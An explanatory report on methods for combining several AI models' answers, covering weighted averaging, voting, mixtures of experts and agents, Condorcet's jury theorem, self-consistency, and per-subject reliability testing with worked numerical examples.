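# Combining the Outputs of Several AI Models: Averaging, Voting and Adaptive Weighting

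## Mixtures of experts, mixtures of agents and fixed rules

Engineers have worked for decades on how to turn several AI models' answers to the same question into a single answer. They first worked with small neural networks and now work mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model continues the text it is given, and if that text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer.

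Suppose a student asks three language models a multiple-choice physics question. Two pick B and the third picks C. A majority vote gives B. But if the third model has by far the best record in physics, its answer might deserve to outweigh the other two, though perhaps not on a question about medieval law. Or a fourth model could read all three answers, including the reasoning, and write its own.

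Commercial products differ in whether a model or the reader decides on the final answer. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), the AI search company Perplexity runs a question on three models at once, and a separate model reviews the results and combines them into a single answer. Microsoft's feature, also called Model Council, puts the question to GPT and Claude, keeps both reports whole and adds a summary of where they agree and differ.

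### Members, rules, weights and gates

A *member* is any model whose output goes into the combination. Researchers call it an "expert" in work on mixtures of experts and an "agent" in work on mixtures of agents. Elsewhere, "agent" usually means a language model with a role ("you are a mathematician") and some tools, such as a calculator or a web search.

The members of an ensemble can all come from one model. In *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) gave one Google model three different prompts to create a medical expert, a physics expert and a computer-science expert.

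An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the members' outputs into one output, such as majority voting or always using the third model's output. Many rules use *weights*, one number per member, which set how much each member's output counts. Weights normally lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A *gate* is a trained function that takes the input (here, the question) and outputs one weight per member, so the third model could get a weight of 0.8 on a physics question and 0.1 on one about medieval law.

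In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) sort methods for combining language models by whether they act before, during or after inference, the running of a trained model. Before inference, a router looks at the question and picks one model to run. During inference, a program combines the models' predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and feeds the result back to all of them before they predict the following one. After inference, a program works with the models' complete answers. Chen and colleagues distinguish these methods from model merging, which blends the internal parameters of several models into one new model and so leaves no separate outputs to combine.

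### Three arrangements that share a vocabulary

In the simplest arrangement, an ensemble with a fixed rule, the models answer separately and a rule chosen in advance combines their outputs. If each model outputs only a label, the rule can count votes. If each outputs probabilities, the rule can average them, which may give a different result. Suppose two models each assign 55% to B and 45% to C, while a third assigns 10% to B and 90% to C. B wins the vote two to one, but the average is 40% for B and 60% for C.

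In symbols, the weighted average is

$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, y_i$$

where $y_i$ is the output of member $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $N$ is the number of members. The plain average is the case where every $w_i$ equals $1/N$. Either the designer sets the weights, typically by making them all equal, or a fitting procedure does. In the version that Tenali and colleagues describe, the procedure finds the weights that work best on a small validation dataset, a set of questions with known answers, and the system then keeps them for every later question.

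Even elaborate systems can combine answers with a simple rule. In *AgentFugue* (2026), a team of agents works on long tasks, each making its own series of tool calls. One way to reach a single answer is a majority vote, with ties broken by self-reported confidence.

A *mixture of experts*, in the form common today, is one neural network. A neural network passes lists of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. In a mixture-of-experts layer the activations go to several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and also to a gate. The layer then adds up the experts' outputs in the proportions that the gate gives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, write a typical layer as

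$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} G_j(x) \, E_j(x) + x$$

Here $E_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$ for the incoming activations $x$, $G_j(x)$ is the gate's weight for that expert, and the last $x$ adds the unchanged input to the sum. A large language model repeats this computation for every token in many successive layers. The gate usually gives a non-zero weight to only a few experts so that the others need not run. The gate and the experts are trained together on the same data.

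So these experts are not ensemble members like the student's three models, because nobody can put the physics question to one expert and read its answer. There may not be a physics expert either, since training determines how the experts divide the work and the division may not follow school subjects.

A *mixture of agents* combines the text that whole models write. Wang and colleagues, who proposed it, arrange language models in layers. Several models, the proposers, each answer the question. A program puts their answers into a prompt together with the question, and the models in the next layer use this prompt to write new answers. After the last round, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. The default set-up had three layers and used six open models. Wang and colleagues instruct the aggregator to merge the responses into one, to allow for some of them being biased or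 wrong, and to do more than copy them.

A mixture of agents stores no weights for combining the models' answers. Wang and colleagues describe the language model as doing the work of both the gate and the experts, since it reads the candidate answers and produces the combined one. If the final text relies more on the third model's answer, only the wording shows it. Some variants bring explicit weights back. In the ordinary version, every model's output goes to every model in the next layer. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces this with a trainable router that chooses the connections according to the context. Its agents also have roles and tools. One is a mathematical analyst with a calculator, a Python interpreter and a search engine.

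The arrangements can also be nested, which adds to the confusion. Three of the six models in Wang and colleagues' default line-up (Mixtral 8x22B, WizardLM 8x22B and DBRX) are themselves mixtures of experts, but each counts as a single member when outputs are combined. Some authors also use the names loosely. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) analyses a method that includes a weighted majority vote, which this report calls an ensemble.

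### Static and dynamic committees

A distinction from the 1990s cuts through most of this. People then spoke of *committee machines*, groups of neural networks that jointly produce one output, and *Pulling It All Together*, a report on a 1993 workshop about combining neural networks, records that the researcher Steven Nowlan stressed the difference between static and dynamic algorithms. The lecture notes of Bullinaria (2015), in *Committee Machines*, give the usual definition. In a static committee the mechanism that combines the outputs does not involve the input. In a dynamic one it does. The two formulas sit side by side in the notes:

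$$y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i(x)\, y_i$$

with $K$ networks in the committee. Both $y_i$ depend on the input, of course, since every network reads it. What matters is the $x$ inside $g_i(x)$. A gate value of zero means that the network has no influence on this input, and a value of one means that it has total control. Seen this way, a router that sends each question to one model is a gate whose weights are all zeros except for a single one.

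The test sorts the arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | What goes into the combination | What sets the weights | Does the question affect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, equal weights | Labels or probabilities | The designer | No |
| Ensemble, fitted weights | Labels or probabilities | A fit to earlier questions | No |
| Mixture of experts | Activations inside one network | A trained gate | Yes |
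| Mixture of agents | Text | The aggregator, implicitly | Yes |

From the beginning, mixtures of experts have used weights that depend on the input. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) describes a set of expert networks and a gating network, which typically receives the same input as the experts and turns it into proportions that add up to one. Hinton, a co-author, explains in his lecture *Mixtures of Experts* that the aim is to do better than averaging the predictors in a way that ignores the particular case, by using the input to help decide which model to rely on.

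Many recent papers open by criticizing static aggregation for ignoring how members' strengths vary from question to question. This criticism applies to ensembles and to agent systems that end in a vote, but not to mixtures of experts.

A mixture of experts is often impractical because the members are commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. As Tenali and colleagues point out, the interface hides the internal representations that a gate inside the network would use. Their method puts the gate outside the models. It computes a numerical summary of the question's text and uses that summary and the members' answers to set each member's weight.

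*AgentFugue* also describes a common rule that is harder to classify, a vote in which each agent's answer counts in proportion to the confidence the agent reports. The rule is static by Bullinaria's test, because it adds up the agents' numbers the same way every time, much as averaging probabilities does, and doesn't use the question as an input. An agent's influence still changes from question to question, because its reported confidence changes. In practice, the rule differs from a gate in that nothing outside the agent checks this confidence, so a model that is confidently wrong about physics gets a large weight on physics questions.

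### Reliability, and the difference between learned and adaptive weights

A member's *reliability* is the probability that it is right. Member $i$ has an overall reliability $p_i$ and a reliability $p_i(x)$ on a particular question $x$. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so $p_i(x)$ can be read as the share of its runs that answer $x$ correctly. $p_i$ and $p_i(x)$ can differ widely. A model that gets 95% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions right will score 80% on a test that is two-thirds history and one-third chemistry, a score that describes its performance on neither subject well.

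*Constant reliability* is the assumption that $p_i(x)$ is the same for every question and does not change over time. Tenali and colleagues hold that static weighted averaging makes this assumption, treating each expert as having a "fixed, global reliability". That is broadly fair, but a vote or an average can be computed whatever the reliabilities are. An assumption about reliability is needed only to claim that fixed weights are good enough, and that claim requires less than constant reliability. If chemistry is harder than history by the same amount for all three of the student's models, their reliabilities vary, but equal weights are as sensible as before. Fixed weights go wrong when the models' ranking changes from one subject to another, for instance when the model that is best at physics is the worst at law.

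*Learned* weights are fitted to data, while *adaptive* weights change with the question or over time. Weights can be either one without the other. For example, the $w_i$ that a system fits on a validation dataset and then freezes are learned but not adaptive. Tenali and colleagues write $w_i$ for frozen weights and $w_i(x)$ for weights that depend on the context.

AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", adapts only during training. Choe (2008) explains in *Committee Machines* that the method trains a series of weak models, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and gives a larger vote to a model with a smaller error. After training, the votes are the same for every input, so Choe lists boosting among the static structures despite its name.

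Weights can also change without a trained gate. Chen and colleagues describe a method that reweights the models at every token according to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. The lower a model's perplexity on the text so far, the more weight it gets.

A gate is both learned and adaptive. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but the weights it outputs vary from question to question. *SALUS* (2026) applies such weights to whole agents. Its agents check the items in test sets for software that translates plain-language requests into SQL, the standard database query language, and each agent returns a yes-or-no verdict. A trained model estimates how reliable each agent is on that item. The system adds up the estimates for the agents that answered "yes", divides by the total for all agents that returned a valid verdict, and outputs "yes" if the result is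 at least one half.

Suppose five agents vote, and each vote is weighted by the agent's estimated reliability. Three vote "yes" with estimates of 0.55 each, and two vote "no" with 0.9 each. "Yes" gets 1.65 out of 3.45, or about 48%, so the minority wins. This could not happen with three agents if all of them were estimated to be better than a coin flip, because two weights above 0.5 add up to more than 1, and no single weight can exceed 1. The student's physics specialist would therefore lose to the other two under this rule, however good the estimates were, unless at least one of the others was estimated to be worse than chance.

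Weights can also adapt over time without depending on the question. For example, a company might recompute its weights every Monday from the previous week's results. The committee is then static within each week, so a physics question and a law question asked on Tuesday get the same weights, but those weights may be different a month later.

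## Combining outputs by averaging or voting

A fixed rule needs no training or record of past results. The available rules depend on whether the models output labels, probabilities, numbers or free text. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that groups of language models mostly reach a single answer by majority vote, by handing the decision to a judge, or by continuing until they all agree.

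### Labels

With labels, a program counts how many members gave each answer and returns the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $a_i$ is member $i$'s answer, the term after the sum is 1 if $a_i = a$ and 0 otherwise, and arg max picks the answer with the highest count. Strictly, this is a *plurality* vote, since a *majority* requires more than half of the votes. If five members split 2–1–1–1, there is a plurality winner but no majority. Many papers call both rules majority voting, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) distinguishes them. Its majority rule returns an answer only if at least three of five models agree, and otherwise abstains.

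Voting needs a rule for breaking ties. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), the simple vote picks at random among the tied labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), in which eleven language models vote on labels for texts, uses the tied label that comes first alphabetically, so a second run over the same votes gives the same result. Only 0.44% of its votes ended in a tie. Ties are a bigger concern for small panels, since a panel of two ties whenever its members disagree.

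A member may also return no usable answer. The program can ignore that member, or it can require a fixed number of votes, so that a missing answer has the same effect as a vote against. Suppose four of nine members answer "yes", two answer "no" and three give no answer. "Yes" wins by four to two if the program ignores the three, but fails if a label needs five of nine votes. The competition entry in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) used the five-vote threshold. One optional component controlled three of the nine votes and never named the most common label, so it always counted as three votes against that label.

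### Probabilities

If each member gives a probability to every option, the program can take the arithmetic average, option by option. It can also take the *geometric average*: multiply the $N$ probabilities for an option, take the $N$-th root, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. With weights $w_i$ that sum to one, this is

$$P(a) = \frac{\prod_{i} P_i(a)^{w_i}}{\sum_{b} \prod_{i} P_i(b)^{w_i}}$$

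where $P_i(a)$ is the probability that member $i$ gives to option $a$, and the bottom line adds up the same product over all options $b$.

The geometric average is much more sensitive than the arithmetic average to probabilities near zero. Suppose two members give "yes" 90% and a third gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic average is 60% and the geometric average, after rescaling, is 30%. If the third member lowers its probability to 0.0001%, the arithmetic average is still 60%, but the geometric average drops to 4%. If the third member gives "yes" exactly zero, the geometric average is zero regardless of the other members' probabilities. For this reason, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define the geometric rule only for members that give every option some probability. Otherwise, every option might get zero from at least one member, and the averages could not be rescaled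 to sum to 100%.

Despite its veto, the geometric average has a property that the arithmetic average lacks. It gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose one member gives "yes" 90% and another gives it 10%, so that both rules give 50%. Now evidence arrives that is three times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no". Updating the combined 50% gives 75%. If each member updates first, they move to about 96% and 25%. The geometric average of those is also 75%, but the arithmetic average is 61%.

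Dietrich and List argue that the geometric rule suits members who all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If each member instead has private evidence, neither average is right. If three experts start at 50% and each reaches 90% from separate evidence, their combined confidence should be 99.9%, because multiplying their odds of 9 to 1 gives 729 to 1. That would usually be too confident for language models answering the same question, which seem closer to the case of shared information because they read the same prompt and learned from overlapping text.

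Each member's weight has to be the same for every option within a question, even if one member seems more reliable on option B and another on option C. Otherwise the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. For example, if the first member gives B 90% and C 10%, and the second gives B 20% and C 80%, then weighting the first 0.8 on B and 0.2 on C, and the second 0.2 on B and 0.8 on C, gives 76% for B and 66% for C, a total of 142%.

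The geometric average, like the arithmetic average, can give a different answer from a vote. With "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, "yes" wins the vote, but the arithmetic average is 0.38 and the geometric average is 0.30. Voting ignores how far each member's probability is from 0.5. This discards useful information if the third member is right about 95% of the time when it outputs 0.05, but it protects the result if that member outputs extreme values on everything. Testing the member on questions with known answers shows which case applies.

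### Numbers and free text

For numbers such as prices or temperatures, the usual choices are the mean and the median. The median is less affected by extreme values. The mean of 40, 42 and 400 is about 161, while the median is 42 and would still be 42 if the last number were four million. But the median is less precise when the errors follow a bell curve and no member is wildly off. In that case, the median of a large panel has a variance about 57% larger than the mean's. Neither rule suits a question with one exact answer. If two members solve an equation and get 12 while a third gets 15, the mean of 13 is almost certainly wrong, and a vote is the better rule.

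Free-text answers need processing before votes are counted, because "18", "$18.00" and "eighteen dollars" are different strings for the same answer. The formula in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore extracts a final answer from each text and counts votes over the extracted answers. For arithmetic questions, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) took the first number after the words "The answer is" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

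Mistakes in this step look like disagreement between the members. In Althoubi's (2026) *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. After Althoubi removed the responses that matched none of the options, four different answers remained.

An essay or a diagnosis in prose has no final answer to extract, but a program can still group the responses that mean the same thing and return one from the largest group. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggest that it would extend to open text given a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. The result then depends heavily on how the responses are grouped. For example, "heart attack" may win only if "myocardial infarction" is in the same group.

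### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose each member's estimate is the truth plus an error $e_i$, that the errors are zero on average, and that each has variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and dividing a sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\right) = \frac{1}{N^2}\cdot N\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The typical error is the square root of the variance. If nine independent forecasts are each typically 6 degrees off, their average is therefore typically 2 degrees off, because forecasts that are too high cancel those that are too low. An error that all the members share does not cancel. If every forecast is 5 degrees too warm, the average of a thousand forecasts is also 5 degrees too warm. If the errors are partly shared, the variance stops falling at some level above zero as members are added.

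The same calculation shows why equally good members should get equal weights. With weights $w_i$, the variance is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$. For three members, this is $0.33\sigma^2$ with equal weights and $0.38\sigma^2$ with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Unequal weights help only if some members are better than others.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the counterpart for votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. This version assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right then increases with group size, counting only odd sizes, and approaches 1.

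If three independent voters are each right with probability $p = 0.7$, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for one voter.

Two more voters can change the outcome only if the first three were split two to one. If only one of the three was right (probability 0.189), the majority becomes right when both new voters are right (0.49), which adds 0.093 to its accuracy. If two of the three were right (0.441), the majority becomes wrong when both new voters are wrong (0.09), which subtracts 0.040. The net gain of 0.053 raises the majority's accuracy to 0.837 with five voters. The gain is larger than the loss whenever $p$ is above one half, which is why the theorem holds. When $p$ is below one half, the loss is larger, and extra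 voters make the majority less accurate.

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.9997 |

If a coin flip settles ties, a panel of four voters is exactly as accurate as a panel of three, and a panel of six is exactly as accurate as a panel of five.

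Requiring more agreement makes answers more reliable but leaves more questions unanswered. Suppose the three voters with $p = 0.7$ answer only when they are unanimous. They are unanimously right on 34.3% of questions and unanimously wrong on 2.7%, so they answer 37% of the questions and get 93% of those right. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*. Their strictest ensembles gave much more trustworthy answers, while the number of questions answered fell relatively little. They recommend such ensembles for work like healthcare and data annotation, where a person can handle the unanswered questions.

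Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual preferences can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Tillmann infers from this that no optimal way of combining agents' answers exists. The inference is weak for questions of fact, because Arrow's theorem concerns preferences, where no outside standard makes one ranking correct. A physics question has a right answer, so we can compare two rules by counting how often each one gives it.

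### What the fixed rules assume

The theorem's guarantee and the case for weighting members equally both depend on four assumptions: members are better than chance, they are as reliable as one another, their reliability is the same on every question, and their errors are independent.

*Better than chance* means above one half only when there are two options. With more options a vote can succeed at lower accuracy. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are diverse. If seven wrong answers get 10% each, the right one is still the most common. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a proof of the general statement. If members' answers are independent draws from the same distribution, a plurality vote returns the distribution's most frequent answer with probability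 at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the gap in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. In the example $m = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, so 400 votes guarantee at least 99.7%. The bound is loose, and far fewer votes would do. But if one wrong answer attracts 35% and the right one 30%, the vote settles on the wrong one, and more voters only make that more certain.

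The condition that members be equally reliable matters because weak members can outvote a strong one. If one member is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the strong member alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better.

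The condition that advisers be equally reliable on every question is easy to overlook, because a benchmark score averages over questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compare two sets of questions for a panel of 14 advisers. In one set, every adviser has a 0.7 chance of being right on each question, and the majority is right 94% of the time. In the other, the chance is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the rest. The average is still 0.7, but the majority is right only 76% of the time. Equal weights are still correct here, but a forecast based on the average overstates how much voting helps.

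Models that do not see each other's answers may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never communicate can make the same mistakes because they share evidence or ways of thinking. For language models, the shared influence might be a misleading phrase in the question or a false claim that appears in everyone's training data. In a version of the theorem that allows for such questions, adding voters brings the majority's accuracy only up to the share of questions where the circumstances favour the truth, so if 20% of questions are misleading, the limit is 80%.

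### Self-consistency

*Self-consistency*, a common method, satisfies most of these assumptions by construction. A single model answers the same question many times, and a program takes the most common answer. The answers differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. Wang and colleagues prompted four models to reason step by step, sampled 40 outputs per question, and counted only the final answers.

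All the samples come from the same model, prompt and settings, so each has the same probability $p(x)$ of being right on question $x$, and one draw does not affect the next. Sasahara and colleagues note that Condorcet's model is then exact for questions with two possible verdicts. Nothing known in advance distinguishes one sample from another, so equal weights are the natural choice.

Votes might be weighted by the probability that the model gave to each output. Wang and colleagues tried this with Google's PaLM model, adjusting the probabilities for length. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain vote 74.4%. The model gave nearly the same probability to all of its outputs, so the weights hardly differed. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote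 after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and where they differed the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Voting with equal weights cannot help when the model's most common answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but lowered it on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed many small losses. Voting pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time and a large vote almost never. If the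 model gives the right answer 45% of the time and no other answer more than 30%, a large vote is almost always right, a gain of more than 50 points.

Self-consistency once brought large improvements, raising PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4%. The gains on recent models are much smaller. On 500 maths problems, Althoubi found that taking eight samples instead of one raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for models that reason at length before they answer and by 3.5 for models that do not. The reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time, and the extra samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains level off early and that, in some set-ups, accuracy falls when the number of samples is high.

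Reasoning also makes a model more likely to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi ran the same models with their reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on the maths problems. Correct answers can outvote scattered mistakes, but a mistake repeated often enough wins the vote. In Althoubi's data, reasoning roughly offset this harm by reducing the number of problems on which most of a model's answers were wrong.

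### Why a good panel still looks divided

A person who consults several models sees the individual answers as well as the majority. Sasahara and colleagues asked how often such a panel would look divided if Condorcet's assumptions held perfectly. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers are on each side, so that a lone dissenter doesn't count. For $N$ advisers with accuracy $p$, the probability of a split is

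$$1 - (1-p)^{N-1}\big(Np + 1 - p\big) - p^{N-1}\big(N(1-p) + p\big)$$

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. With five advisers at 0.7, the panel splits three to two on 44% of questions. With 20 advisers at 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is still split on 61% of questions. For any accuracy below 100%, the probability of a split approaches 1 as the panel grows.

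So both the chance of a correct majority and the chance of a split approach certainty. Which does so faster depends on whether $p$ is above or below 0.8. In a large panel, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like $p^N$, while the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^N$. These rates are equal when $p^2 = 4p(1-p)$, or $p = 0.8$. When $p$ is 0.8 or higher, a correct majority is more likely than a split at every panel size. When $p$ is lower, splits eventually become more likely, first at 6 advisers for $p = 0.6$, at 14 for $p = 0.7$ and at 32 for $p = 0.75$. A split panel can still have a correct majority, and adding advisers still makes the majority more accurate.

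The margin of a vote tells a reader more than the fact that the advisers disagreed, and it is reasonable to trust a narrow majority less. At $p = 0.7$, the majority of 14 advisers is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. In this model only the difference between the two sides matters, so an 8 to 6 majority is as reliable as two advisers who agree.

A split doesn't show whether the panel is worse than chance, because advisers with an accuracy of 0.3 split exactly as often as advisers with an accuracy of 0.7. The boundary at 0.8 applies to accuracy on a single question, not to a benchmark average. For 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 on every question, a split is slightly more likely than a correct majority (95% against 94%). If their accuracy is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half, the average is still 0.7, but a split is less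 likely than a correct majority (73% against 76%).

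## Checking whether each model is equally reliable on every question

Fixed weights work poorly when the models' ranking changes from one kind of question to another. A good average score can hide these changes, so finding them requires testing each model on each subject.

### What constant reliability requires

In symbols, constant reliability is the condition

$$p_i(x) = p_i \quad \text{for every question } x \text{, at all times.}$$

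The condition applies to each model separately, so some models may be more reliable than others. If one model is right on 90% of every kind of question and another on 60%, both satisfy it. Equal weights would be a mistake for this pair, but unequal weights that stay fixed across questions would work.

The condition fails when a model's accuracy depends on the question, for example on its subject, its difficulty or the way the prompt presents the task. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) tests six models on recommending what a student should do next. The models' average accuracies ranged from 75.5% to 86.0%, but the averages for the best and worst of four prompt versions differed by 36.8 points, and the order of the models changed from one version to another.

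Reliability can also change when a provider updates a model or when someone optimises against the panel. If a company trains a new model to get high scores from three judge models, the training favours any bad answers the judges score highly, so the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers is no longer a good guide to their accuracy on the new model's answers.

These worries are older than language models. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, combined the judgements of volunteers who looked for supernovae in astronomical images. They noted that earlier statistical models assumed constant performance, and extended their own to track changes in each volunteer's performance. Their model also gives each volunteer a separate accuracy for each true answer, because a person can spot nearly every real supernova and still report many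 false ones. Costa, Farias and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Multiple Algorithms in Classifier Ensembles using Generalized Mixture Functions*, raised the same objection to fixed weights that many recent papers begin with.

### Three specialists

Suppose a panel has a physics model, a law model and a medical model. Each is right 90% of the time in its own subject and 55% of the time in the other two. Each question has two possible answers, the three subjects are equally common, and the models' errors on any given question are independent.

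On every question, one member is the specialist and the other two are barely better than a coin flip. The majority is right in three cases:

- All three are right: $0.9 \times 0.55 \times 0.55 = 0.272$.
- The specialist and one other are right: $0.9 \times 2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.446$.
- The specialist is wrong and the other two are right: $0.1 \times 0.55 \times 0.55 = 0.030$.

Majority voting has a total accuracy of 0.748, while following the right specialist gives 0.90. Ignoring the other two models loses no accuracy, because even when both disagree with the specialist, the odds are about 6 to 1 that the specialist is right.

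Each model's overall accuracy is $(0.9 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3 = 0.667$, so weights based on overall accuracy are all equal. Unequal fixed weights can't reach 0.90 either. If one model's weight exceeds the other two combined, that model decides every question and the panel scores 0.667. Otherwise, any two models can outvote the third, so the result is a plain majority vote, which scores 0.748.

The panel's overall score would not reveal the problem, because three models that are each right 66.7% of the time on every question would reach 74.1% by majority vote, almost the same as the specialists.

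Specialisation has to be strong before it matters this much. If each specialist were right 80% of the time in its own subject and 70% elsewhere, the vote would be right 82.6% of the time, more often than the specialist in the question's subject. With the other two models at 70%, the specialist should decide alone only if its accuracy is above about 84%.

The argument also assumes that each model answers only yes or no. If each model instead gives a probability that matches its real accuracy, the specialist gives its answer 90% and the others give theirs 55%. A plain average then always favors the specialist's answer, even when both other models disagree with it (90%, 45% and 45% average 60%), so equal weights reach an accuracy of 0.90. This fails if the law model is as confident about physics as it is about law.

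### Building the outcome table

The test starts with an outcome table, which has one row per question and one column per member. It also needs a column for the subject, and a separate mark for cases where the program found no answer in a model's response:

| Question | Subject | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | Physics | right | wrong | no answer found |
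| 3 | Law | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | Law | wrong | right | wrong |

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) builds a full table for fourteen models available in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. A complete run cost about $50.

Lee then ran everything again with the same settings, which should have made the models' answers as repeatable as possible, but 221 of the 4,116 results (5.4%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Coding accounted for 73 of the changes and maths for one. Results from a single run are therefore noisier for some subjects than for others, and it is worth filling in the table at least twice.

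The next check is whether the program reads the answers correctly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in every subject, but the program fails to find a quarter of its answers in maths, where the model writes at length. If missing answers count as wrong, the model scores 60% in maths and wrongly appears less reliable there than in other subjects.

Errors of this size are common. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 5% of a small Llama model's responses on one easy science test and in 47% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a program found an answer in 49% of a small Gemma model's full-length responses to science and maths questions, but in about 88% of its shorter ones, so brevity can appear to improve accuracy. Large models have the same problem. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses linguistics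 olympiad problems, reports that more careful extraction raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

The way answers are extracted can also reverse a ranking. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when a program extracted answers by matching patterns in the responses. Qwen did better when people graded the same responses.

Leaving out unreadable answers can bias the comparison, because a model may run out of space mostly on questions it finds hard. In Lee's comparison, Qwen3.7 Plus hit the output limit more often than any other model. When Lee left out the responses that hit the limit, Qwen3.7 Plus came first with 238 correct out of 280, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 245 out of 291. It is better to report scores with and without the unreadable answers, and to read a sample of each model's failures by hand. With a good extractor,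 there may be few failures. In a hand check of 500 responses, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that extraction failed on 1.3%, and just under a third of those failures were answers buried in very long outputs.

### Accuracy by subject

With the table in place, the accuracy of a member in a subject is the share of that subject's rows it got right. If the true accuracy is $p$ and there are $n$ questions, the standard error is

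$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points at an accuracy of 50% and 3 points at 90%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a model that scores 60% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 70%. A hundred questions per subject would easily identify the three specialists, whose accuracies are 90% and 55%, but could not distinguish 75% from 70%. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

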